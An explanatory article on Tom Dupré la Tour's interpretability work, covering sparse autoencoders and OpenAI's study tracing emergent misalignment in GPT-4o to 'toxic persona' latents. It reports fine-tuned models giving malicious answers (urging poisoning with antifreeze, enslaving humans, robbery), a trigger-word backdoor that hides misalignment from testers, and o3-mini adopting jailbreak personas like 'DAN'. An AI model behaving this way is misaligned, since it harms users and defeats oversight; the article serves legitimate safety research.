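# Tom Dupré la Tour's work on sparse autoencoders, persona features and emergent misalignment

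## Who is Tom Dupré la Tour, and what problem does his work address?

Tom Dupré la Tour is a research scientist at OpenAI who works on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally and how this produces their behaviour. With Leo Gao and others he wrote *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), about training very large sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into more readable parts. With Miles Wang and others he wrote *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which they used a sparse autoencoder to study another group's strange finding that a language model taught to give bad answers in one narrow area can become malicious in unrelated areas.

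Dupré la Tour analyzed brain signals before he worked on language models. He graduated from École polytechnique in 2013 and from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in 2015. He then did a doctorate at Télécom ParisTech under Alexandre Gramfort and Yves Grenier, which he defended in November 2018, and went to Berkeley as a postdoc in the neuroscientist Jack Gallant's laboratory. From 2015 to 2022 he was also a core developer of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. By June 2024 he was on OpenAI's Superalignment Interpretability team. In May 2025, after his move to OpenAI, the Gallant Lab announced *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (2025), a tutorial on models that predict fMRI recordings of brain activity from what a person sees or hears. He is its first author.

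The latest dated evidence that Dupré la Tour works at OpenAI is from 1 December 2025, when he and his colleague Dan Mossing published *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* on the company's alignment blog. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, also lists him as an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, on an undated page.

Dupré la Tour describes his work as developing methods to interpret both "brain recordings" and "silicon brain recordings", meaning the numbers inside a large language model. Both contain a great many measurements that nobody designed to be readable. Language models have a large advantage for researchers, who can read every number exactly and change any of them.

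Little of his thinking is public outside joint papers. The main exception is *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 OpenAI post he wrote alone. In it he suggests that training a model to adopt a new persona generally involves suppressing its default one, which he labels as speculation. His broader opinions appear only in statements he signed with others, such as the remark by Wang and colleagues that their project was "a positive update for us" on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders.

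### The thesis: brain rhythms and short waveforms

In *Non-linear models for neurophysiological time series*, Dupré la Tour (2018) criticizes the usual practice of splitting a brain recording into sine waves and studying a few frequency bands, which can mislead neuroscientists about what the recording contains. For example, the alpha rhythm of the visual cortex and the mu rhythm of the motor cortex both peak at around 10 Hz, but their waveforms have different shapes, and a classic frequency analysis fails to tell them apart.

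The first and longer half of the thesis concerns slow rhythms that modulate fast ones. In one recording from a rodent's brain, a strong oscillation at about 3 Hz runs alongside a weaker one at about 80 Hz, and the fast one grows stronger at each peak of the slow one. Researchers had many ways to measure this coupling, but the usual ones gave no measure of how well they fitted the data. Researchers could therefore only choose the filter settings that produced the strongest coupling, which is a poor way to tell whether the coupling is real.

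His alternative was a "driven autoregressive model". An ordinary autoregressive model predicts each value of a signal y from its own p previous values, leaving an unpredictable remainder ε:

y(t) + a₁y(t−1) + … + aₚy(t−p) = ε(t)

In the driven version the coefficients are no longer constants. Each one is a polynomial in a second signal x, the slow rhythm:

aᵢ(x) = aᵢ₀ + aᵢ₁x + … + aᵢₘxᵐ

The model's coefficients change as the slow wave rises and falls, which changes the mix of frequencies the model predicts in y. Because it is a probability model, researchers can compare versions of it by how likely they make data not used to fit them. Dupré la Tour did this on three datasets and found that the size of the slow wave carries useful information, although most analyses of the coupling keep only its phase (the point it has reached in its cycle).

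The second half matters more for what came later. Convolutional sparse coding rests on the assumption that a long recording consists of a few short waveforms, each recurring at scattered moments. Nobody specifies the waveforms in advance. An algorithm learns them from the recording, along with the moments at which they occur, by minimising, for a single signal x,

½‖x − Σₖ zₖ ∗ dₖ‖² + λ Σₖ ‖zₖ‖₁

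Each dₖ is a short waveform with a cap on its size. Each zₖ is a timeline that is zero almost everywhere and positive where the waveform occurs. Convolution (∗) places a copy of the waveform at each of those moments, scaled by the value of zₖ there. The first term of the formula penalises differences between the real signal and the rebuilt one. The second penalises activity on the timelines, with a weight set by λ.

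The second term forces most entries in the timeline to zero, which pushes the algorithm towards waveforms that recur. There are many more unknowns than measurements, so without this term the algorithm could choose a single one-point spike as its only "waveform" and copy the whole recording into the timeline. The reconstruction would be nearly perfect but would reveal nothing about the recording's structure.

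According to his thesis, he was the main contributor to the driven models and the only student who worked on them. The sparse coding work was more collaborative, and he shared the lead on its multichannel version equally with Thomas Moreau.

### Reading a language model's activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers, called activations, contain the information the model has extracted from the text so far. The obvious way to interpret them would be to find out what each of the network's individual units, or neurons, responds to.

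Trying to understand language models by studying individual neurons went badly in practice. In OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), Dupré la Tour and three co-authors give two reasons. Neurons fire in unpredictable patterns and seem to represent many concepts at once, and they are active on practically every input, whereas only a few concepts are relevant to any given passage. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example of how concepts might share neurons. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Anyone who watches only neuron 1 will see it fire for both cats and chairs and make no sense of it. Three neurons cover three concepts this way, but with tens of thousands of neurons, there are millions of possible combinations.

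Cammarata challenges this standard view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence. The best-known examples came from an old image model, including a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames weak tools and ordinary flaws in that model's architecture, and reports that with later architectural improvements 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. The essay extends the claim to most neurons in language models, as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, there is less reason to use tools that untangle activations before anyone studies them, though such tools could still be a convenient way to find things.

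Dupré la Tour's papers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to untangle a model's activations. An SAE is a separate network trained to rebuild those activations from a small number of active parts. An encoder turns the activations x into a very long list of values z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x. Each entry in the list is called a latent, though many researchers say "feature". Each latent has its own direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern of numbers that the decoder adds in proportion to how active the latent is. Researchers work out what a latent represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. One latent from GPT-4 responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed, but many others have no pattern that anyone can identify.

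The resemblance to the thesis is close. In the baseline design that Gao and colleagues set out to improve, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Apart from a factor of one half, these are the two penalties of convolutional sparse coding again, one for bad reconstruction and one for too much activity. Both methods learn a dictionary from the data without labels and then describe each piece of data with a few entries from it. In the thesis the entries are waveforms, which can occur at any moment. In an SAE they are directions, and the SAE treats each token's activations separately, with nothing sliding along in time. The two also differ in how they find the active entries: sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for each new signal, while an SAE's encoder produces its answer in a single pass, which helps when there are billions of tokens to get through.

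Both the thesis and the persona paper also cite the work of Bruno Olshausen and David Field in the 1990s, who learned sparse dictionaries from small patches of natural images. These connections don't prove that the thesis led to the later work. Other groups had already applied SAEs to language models, and Gao and colleagues took their main modification, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents, from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. But Dupré la Tour had spent years on this type of problem before he worked on it in language models.

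His OpenAI work also uses two other operations throughout, fine-tuning and steering. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little more on a much smaller and more specialised dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology scans. Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of a latent's direction in a model's activations while it runs, to see how its answers change. This can test whether a latent affects behaviour, which reading its top-activating texts cannot. A latent may activate whenever a model misbehaves without contributing to the misbehaviour, but if adding its direction makes a well-behaved model misbehave, the direction has some causal effect. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), he and his co-authors say steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", because steered answers sometimes come out incoherent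 or break off.

### The finding that needed explaining

The persona paper explains a puzzling result that Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, published in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they found it by accident while studying how much language models can report about themselves. They had already fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The models then described themselves as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the word "risk" appeared nowhere in the training data.

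The researchers next fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. Nothing in the data marked the code as insecure. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the version of the study that appeared in *Nature*. The researchers also asked the model to rate itself out of 100. It gave 15 for the security of its code and 40 for its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values.

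The researchers followed up on this odd result by asking the model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. They then tried harmless questions, and the model gave alarming answers. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs should enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested muffins with antifreeze in them. The researchers named the effect "emergent misalignment".

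The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was 5.9% on a larger set, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the questions.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study that builds on the experiment, summarises two of the comparison models that help narrow down the cause. One was fine-tuned on secure code and did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code alone does not explain it. The other was fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational reasons, and it did not show the effect either. This second comparison is more informative because the model still learned to write insecure code. The effect seems to depend on what the answer implies about whoever gives it. Giving vulnerable code without warning to someone who wanted working code is what a careless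 or malicious person would do.

Two results suggest that fine-tuning did more than remove the model's safety training. The researchers also tested "jailbroken" models, which they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. If the insecure-code model had only lost its safeguards, it should have behaved like these models. But Quanta Magazine reports that it gave malicious answers to innocuous questions such as "What's your wish?" much more often. It also refused the napalm request, which a model without safeguards would presumably have helped with.

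GPT-3.5 Turbo also showed the effect, at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed almost none unless the question called for code. Open models showed it too, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 1488, instead of code had a similar result. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. This model was more misaligned than the original insecure-code model when the trigger was present, but its answers were fine 99.9% of the time when it was absent, so a tester who did not know the word would have found almost nothing wrong.

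Betley's group could rule out some explanations, but Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, said, "We don't think we have a full explanation of why this happens." All of the group's evidence came from what the models wrote. Dupré la Tour and his colleagues at OpenAI had a sparse autoencoder, which let them look at what had changed inside the models.

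## How do TopK sparse autoencoders work, and how good are they?

In June 2024 Gao and colleagues published a method for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) much larger than most earlier ones, and used it to train one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Large SAEs had been difficult to train because the penalty that keeps most latents at zero also distorts the active ones, and because many latents in a large SAE stop activating entirely.

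Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better than TopK, the rule central to the 2024 paper, and many researchers expect less of SAEs than they did then. But Dupré la Tour's work on emergent misalignment depends on an SAE with 2.1 million latents, so the abilities and limits of SAEs matter for the rest of his research.

### A fixed number of active latents

The baseline SAE has this encoder and decoder:

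z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the list of activations for one token, E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each row of E is the direction that activates one latent, and the matching column of D is the direction that latent adds to the reconstruction. The loss is still ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the second term is the L1 penalty.

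The purpose of the penalty is to limit how many latents are active, but what it actually charges for is how active they are. A case with one latent and one number shows the effect. Suppose the right value is x and the SAE chooses z to minimise

(x − z)² + λz

The slope of this expression is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. With x = 1 and λ = 0.2, the expression is therefore smallest at z = 0.9, where it equals 0.19, compared with 0.2 at the correct value of z = 1. Researchers call this underestimation shrinkage. A larger λ makes it worse, but researchers need a larger λ if they want fewer active latents.

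TopK removes the penalty. The encoder becomes

z = TopK(E(x − b))

and keeps only the k largest values. Suppose it computes 0.3, 2.1, −0.4, 1.7 and 0.9 for five latents, with k = 2. The output is 0, 2.1, 0, 1.7, 0. A ReLU would have kept four of the five. The two survivors keep their full values, and training only has to minimise ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers can also set the number of active latents directly, when before they had to try several values of λ and count how many latents each one left active.

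Dupré la Tour tested how much shrinkage matters in real SAEs. He froze a trained SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, then adjusted only the values of those latents to reduce the error. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs, as expected if the penalty had been holding them down, while the changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and not consistently up or down. The adjustment closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so shrinkage can't be the whole reason TopK did better. Presumably TopK also learns better directions or chooses better latents to activate.

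### Latents that stop firing

Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. A dead latent has no effect on the reconstruction, so ordinary training can't adjust it and it tends to stay dead. Anthropic researchers had trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. When Gao and colleagues did nothing to prevent latents from dying in tests on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, up to 90% of them died.

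One of their two remedies is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder (E = Dᵀ), so that each latent starts out responding to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. The two matrices can then diverge during training.

The other remedy gives dead latents something to do. After the SAE has produced its reconstruction, there is some leftover error, e = x − x̂. The training code takes the dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, uses them to produce an estimate ê of this error, and adds a small extra term to the loss:

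‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. Dead latents therefore learn to represent whatever the living ones have missed, and some of them become useful enough to activate normally. This adds about 10% to the cost of training.

Gao and colleagues used both remedies when they trained a 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of its latents were dead. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 90%, which comes from an SAE of a different size on a different model. But larger SAEs generally have a higher share of dead latents, which makes the 7% more impressive.

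### What more latents buy

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, as a function of the total number of latents n and the number active per token k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ log k + βₙ log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. This α is unrelated to the weight in the previous formula. The error is normalised so that an SAE scores 1 if it always guesses the average activation and 0 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly.

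At k = 32, the first term is about 0.16 for 1 million latents and 0.10 for 16 million. The second term is about 0.20 for both, because it doesn't depend on n. The total falls from about 0.36 to about 0.30, and no number of latents would bring it below 0.20. Halving the first term takes roughly 70 times as many latents. These predictions are for SAEs trained until they stop improving. The 16-million-latent SAE wasn't trained that long, for lack of computing power.

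The floor of 0.20 surprised the researchers, since a big enough SAE could in principle rebuild anything. Their best guess is that some of a model's activity has little structure for an SAE to learn. When they trained SAEs on random noise, adding latents helped much less than it did on real GPT-2 activations, which is consistent with this guess. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

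### Four measures of quality

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a useful SAE. With unlimited latents and k = 1, an SAE could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent, but those latents would explain nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore used four other measures.

Downstream loss measures how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction instead of its own activations. With the largest SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On an older and more common measure, which compares the SAE with setting the activations to zero, the same SAE scores 98.2%. This score is so high because zeroing a layer damages the model's predictions so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. In July 2024, Bushnaq (2024) complained in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*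 that many people outside the field didn't realise how much damage SAEs do, and estimated that the best ones typically cut a model's effective compute to less than a tenth or a hundredth. His estimate is for one SAE at one layer, and tracing a computation through several layers takes several SAEs. Leo Gao replied that he basically agreed.

Probe loss measures whether an SAE has learned concepts that researchers expect a model to have. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of a review or the language of a text, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each answer. Scores improved during training, although the SAE never saw the labels. The measure is limited because people chose the concepts, and a model may use different ones.

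A latent is explainable if a simple description can predict when it activates. Descriptions are often too broad. One feature in earlier work activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an automated scoring method gave a high score to the description "stop", which covers every real case but also many false ones. To catch such errors, Gao and colleagues used an algorithm that writes short word patterns with wildcards, then checked how many activations each pattern caught and how many of its predictions were right. The patterns for TopK latents caught over 1.5 times as many activations as those for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false alarms. But word patterns are crude, and can't describe a latent that tracks an abstract idea.

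The last measure, ablation sparsity, is how narrow a latent's effects are. The researchers switched off one latent at a time in GPT-2 small and looked at how the model's predictions changed over the next few tokens. If a latent stands for one specific thing, removing it should change the odds of only a few words. By their measure, removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the possible predictions, compared with 60% for removing one of the raw numbers in the model's activations.

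All four measures generally improved with more latents. A higher k improved the probe and ablation results but made latents harder to explain. When inspected by hand, most latents in the GPT-2 SAEs seemed interpretable. The GPT-4 latents included more sophisticated ones, such as latents that respond to the same concept in several languages. However, a large fraction of the randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet "adequately monosemantic", meaning they didn't fit a single recognisable concept.

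### What Dupré la Tour contributed

According to the paper's contributions appendix, Gabriel Goh suggested TopK, and Leo Gao wrote the training code and ran most of the experiments on scaling and architecture, including those on remedies for dead latents. Dupré la Tour was one of three "core research contributors", with Henk Tillman and Jeffrey Wu.

Besides shrinkage, he studied what happens when researchers change k after training. An SAE trained with k = 32, for example, still works with fewer active latents, and it gradually improves as k rises to 32 and slightly beyond. After that, the error gets substantially worse, as if the SAE had overfitted to the k it was trained with. His solution, Multi-TopK, trains on two values of k at once, for instance with the loss L(k) + L(4k)/8. The resulting SAE works across the whole range, though it does slightly worse at k itself. It also works if researchers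 replace the fixed number of active latents with a fixed threshold, so that some tokens get more latents than others.

He also built and trained two rival designs to compare with TopK. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced the first, Gated SAEs, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Gated SAEs use separate calculations to decide which latents are active and how active they are. The second design, ProLU SAEs, sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. Tuning the rivals matters because a new method can easily look good next to badly tuned competitors. For the Gated SAEs on GPT-2, the team tried five penalty strengths and three learning rates. Gated SAEs balanced error against sparsity about as well as TopK, while ReLU and ProLU did worse.

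He also helped with the scaling laws for k and language model size, and he studied different layers of GPT-2 small. Latents from earlier layers were easier to explain with word patterns, while those from later layers did better on the probe tasks.

The "latent sub-spaces" credited to Dupré la Tour in the appendix are a finding about how a model organises its activations. If a model keeps different kinds of information in separate groups of dimensions, each latent should respond mainly to one group. Refining an idea and code from Carroll Wainwright, he took the directions that activate each latent, rotated the space to make any grouping visible, and sorted the latents by which dimensions they use. Two blurry groups appeared. About 25% of the latents mostly used 25% of the dimensions, and the other 75% mostly used the rest. Each latent in the smaller group activated on effectively fewer than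 100 different tokens, while some in the larger group activated on up to 1,000. The smaller group may mainly record which word the model is reading, but this hasn't been established.

### Better designs and harder tests

Gao and colleagues listed as their first limitation that TopK gives every token exactly k latents, however much or little there is to represent. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead kept the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so that k became an average. Some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80. BatchTopK rebuilt activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU, which uses learned thresholds, on GPT-2, but on Gemma it usually damaged the model's predictions more than JumpReLU did. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test whether people could interpret the latents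 any better.

Better reconstruction may be of little use if the latents don't match the true features, and a low error doesn't guarantee that they do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. This is a normalised error of 0.29, close to what the 2024 formula predicts for 16 million latents at k = 32. Real activations may be easier or harder than this artificial data.

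The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only these weights when training an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and found that just 30% of features appeared in both versions. TopK SAEs were less consistent than ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but shouldn't be treated as a list of the features the model really uses.

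Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across training runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly respond to rare surface details of the text and matter little individually. Groups of these unstable features also tend to cover the same small region of activation space in each run, but divide it up differently. This makes instability less alarming, though it is still worth looking for a latent in a second SAE before basing an argument on it.

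The most influential criticism came from practical tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers, or "probes", built on SAE latents with probes built directly on a model's activations, using 113 datasets. They expected SAEs to help when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, since a few meaningful latents should leave less room for error. To make the test realistic, they measured whether adding SAE probes to the standard methods available to choose from improved results. On average, it did not. With plenty of clean data, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and overall accuracy fell slightly. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

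Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on types of jailbreak the probes had not seen. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes using a single SAE latent failed even on the training data, and those using about 20 latents did well on familiar types of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then stopped prioritising basic SAE research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

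The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed what these experiments show. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Neel Nanda, who worked on both probing studies, replied that he had changed his mind because of many disappointing results taken together, and that such a wide gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

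Marks has a point about the sparse probes, but his objection doesn't apply to another of DeepMind's results. The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, with no restriction to a few latents, and these did significantly worse on new jailbreaks too, so the SAEs themselves had lost relevant information.

All these tests start with a concept that people have already named and labelled, and someone with good labels probably doesn't need an SAE. The better case for SAEs is that they can suggest what to look for when nobody knows, as with emergent misalignment. Even Smith and colleagues were enthusiastic about using them to debug mysterious failures.

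### Are individual neurons readable after all?

In 2026 a different challenge to SAEs gained ground. Several groups argued that researchers had given up too early on neurons, the individual units in a language model's feed-forward blocks. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with SAE latents. In an October essay, Cammarata roughly estimated how readable neurons are in the open model Qwen3-32B. When each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, the estimate is that about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on where one draws the line between one concept and two.

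Goodfire followed with a more technical study of a different Qwen model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92% of activations among the neurons studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

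Anthropic published supporting evidence on 23 November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. A neuron may fire on many unrelated inputs, but it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they tried using neurons for safety work and found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

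None of this contradicts the comparisons in the 2024 paper, because Gao and colleagues never compared their latents with feed-forward neurons. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, and found that latents were clearly easier to work with than their baseline, the raw numbers in that stream. The newer question is whether latents are also better than neurons, which need no extra training.

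Critics think the optimism about neurons has gone too far. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. A more specific objection concerns scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token, which would make its reasoning much longer to follow neuron by neuron.

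## How did persona features explain and reverse emergent misalignment in GPT-4o?

Wang and colleagues traced emergent misalignment to a small set of latents in GPT-4o, mostly related to toxic speech or sarcasm. These latents became more active after training on bad answers. Adding the direction of the strongest latent to the original GPT-4o made it malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. Brief further training on good answers also removed nearly all of the misbehaviour in one model.

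Wang and colleagues released the paper in June 2025. In October they added two authors, a test of model size, and an appendix on latents that become less active. They then published it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

Dupré la Tour is one of six core contributors. According to an appendix, he designed and implemented the method for finding the latents, identified the most important one, and studied how its activity relates to misalignment and to the training loss. Miles Wang and Olivia Watkins trained most of the models and built most of the evaluations, Ryan Chi introduced the reinforcement learning experiments, and Dan Mossing led the analyses of retraining and reward hacking.

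### When the effect appears

Betley's group had mainly used insecure code. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user requests in each of eight other areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. GPT-4o also wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. For a user who gets nosebleeds after using a sauna, the obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily low-dose aspirin beforehand to thin the blood.

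Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the nine areas, including code, made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

The researchers tested each model for misalignment with 44 prompts taken from Betley's group. A grader model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was, and the misalignment score is the percentage of answers rated 4 or 5. An answer had to show malicious intent or encourage illegal or unethical acts to get one of these ratings, so wishing for more power was not enough. The researchers replaced refusals and garbled, off-topic or absurd answers with new samples. If more than 5% of a model's answers were garbled or off-topic, they generally used a version from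 earlier in training. They read a sample of high-scoring answers from every model they called misaligned.

Models trained on bad advice typically had misalignment scores around 60%, compared with about 18% for the insecure-code model. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to how they made the data. The code model also tends to answer ordinary questions with code, which doesn't count as misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, perhaps because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd replies, which the score excludes.

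Safety training made little difference to these results. The researchers repeated the experiments on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Its misalignment score was 7% before fine-tuning, and about half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to users with ordinary problems. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained models. In the GPT-4o family, models with more pretraining tended to become more misaligned.

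All these models had learned by imitating written answers. Another language model had written those answers on instructions to be wrong, so the fine-tuned models might have been copying subtle traces of its behaviour. Reinforcement learning is a good test of this because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. The researchers trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice. It also became misaligned in several areas, and a helpful-only version became more so. They took this as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

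Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its own. After training that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak). Fewer than a tenth of the chains of thought mentioned another persona, but such mentions were clearly more common in models rewarded for bad advice than in models rewarded for good advice.

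### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Dupré la Tour and his team compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning to find out what had changed inside the model, an approach known as model diffing. They used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active for each token. They had trained it on the middle layer of the base model (GPT-4o before it learned to be a chat assistant), using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. Because they expected the features that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining, they applied this SAE unchanged to the fine-tuned models.

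The method has four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts. For each latent i, compute the change in its average activation, Δᵢ = z̄ᵢ(after) − z̄ᵢ(before).
2. Rank the latents by Δᵢ, averaged over nine misaligned models, one for each area. A latent's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest rise.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents and grade its answers. Steering replaces the activations h of every token with h + s·m·dᵢ, where dᵢ is the latent's direction scaled to length 1, m is the typical size of the activations and s is the strength.
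4. Interpret the latents with the strongest effects by looking at the texts that activate them most.

In the third step, the researchers used a strength of s = 0.4 for all 1,000 latents and took the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 on each of these and chose the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then kept the ten strongest latents.

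Ranking latents by how much their activity rose makes the search feasible, since grading steered answers for all 2.1 million would be impractical. But a large rise in activity is a poor guide to what causes misalignment. None of the nine latents ranked above #10 made the final ten, which included one ranked #573. Dupré la Tour and Mossing later acknowledged that the ranking may exclude the most important latents before anyone tests them.

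### Toxic and sarcastic characters

The original GPT-4o has a misalignment score of 0%. Steering it with each of the ten latents gave these scores:

| Latent | What activates it | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | 57% |
| #89 | Satirical bad advice | 43% |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech | 38% |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 23% |
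| #340 | Sarcastic accounts of what not to do | 15% |
| #274 | Conflict in fan fiction | 9% |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | 8% |
| #249 | Understatement in fiction | 7% |
| #269 | Scathing reviews | 6% |
| #573 | First-person narrative | 6% |

Wang and colleagues call latent #10 the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, it activates most on quotes from morally questionable characters. OpenAI published one example, a wartime transcript of German airmen laughing about their attacks on English towns. When steered with this latent, GPT-4o answers like a comically evil villain.

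The best evidence that #10 has to do with characters comes from jailbreaks, since these findings would also fit a latent for nasty language in general. Persona jailbreaks tell the model to become someone else, while other types use different tricks, such as presenting a harmful request as historical research. The researchers measured the latent's peak activity on thousands of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activated it more than a random ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and more than a random jailbreak of another type 93% of the time.

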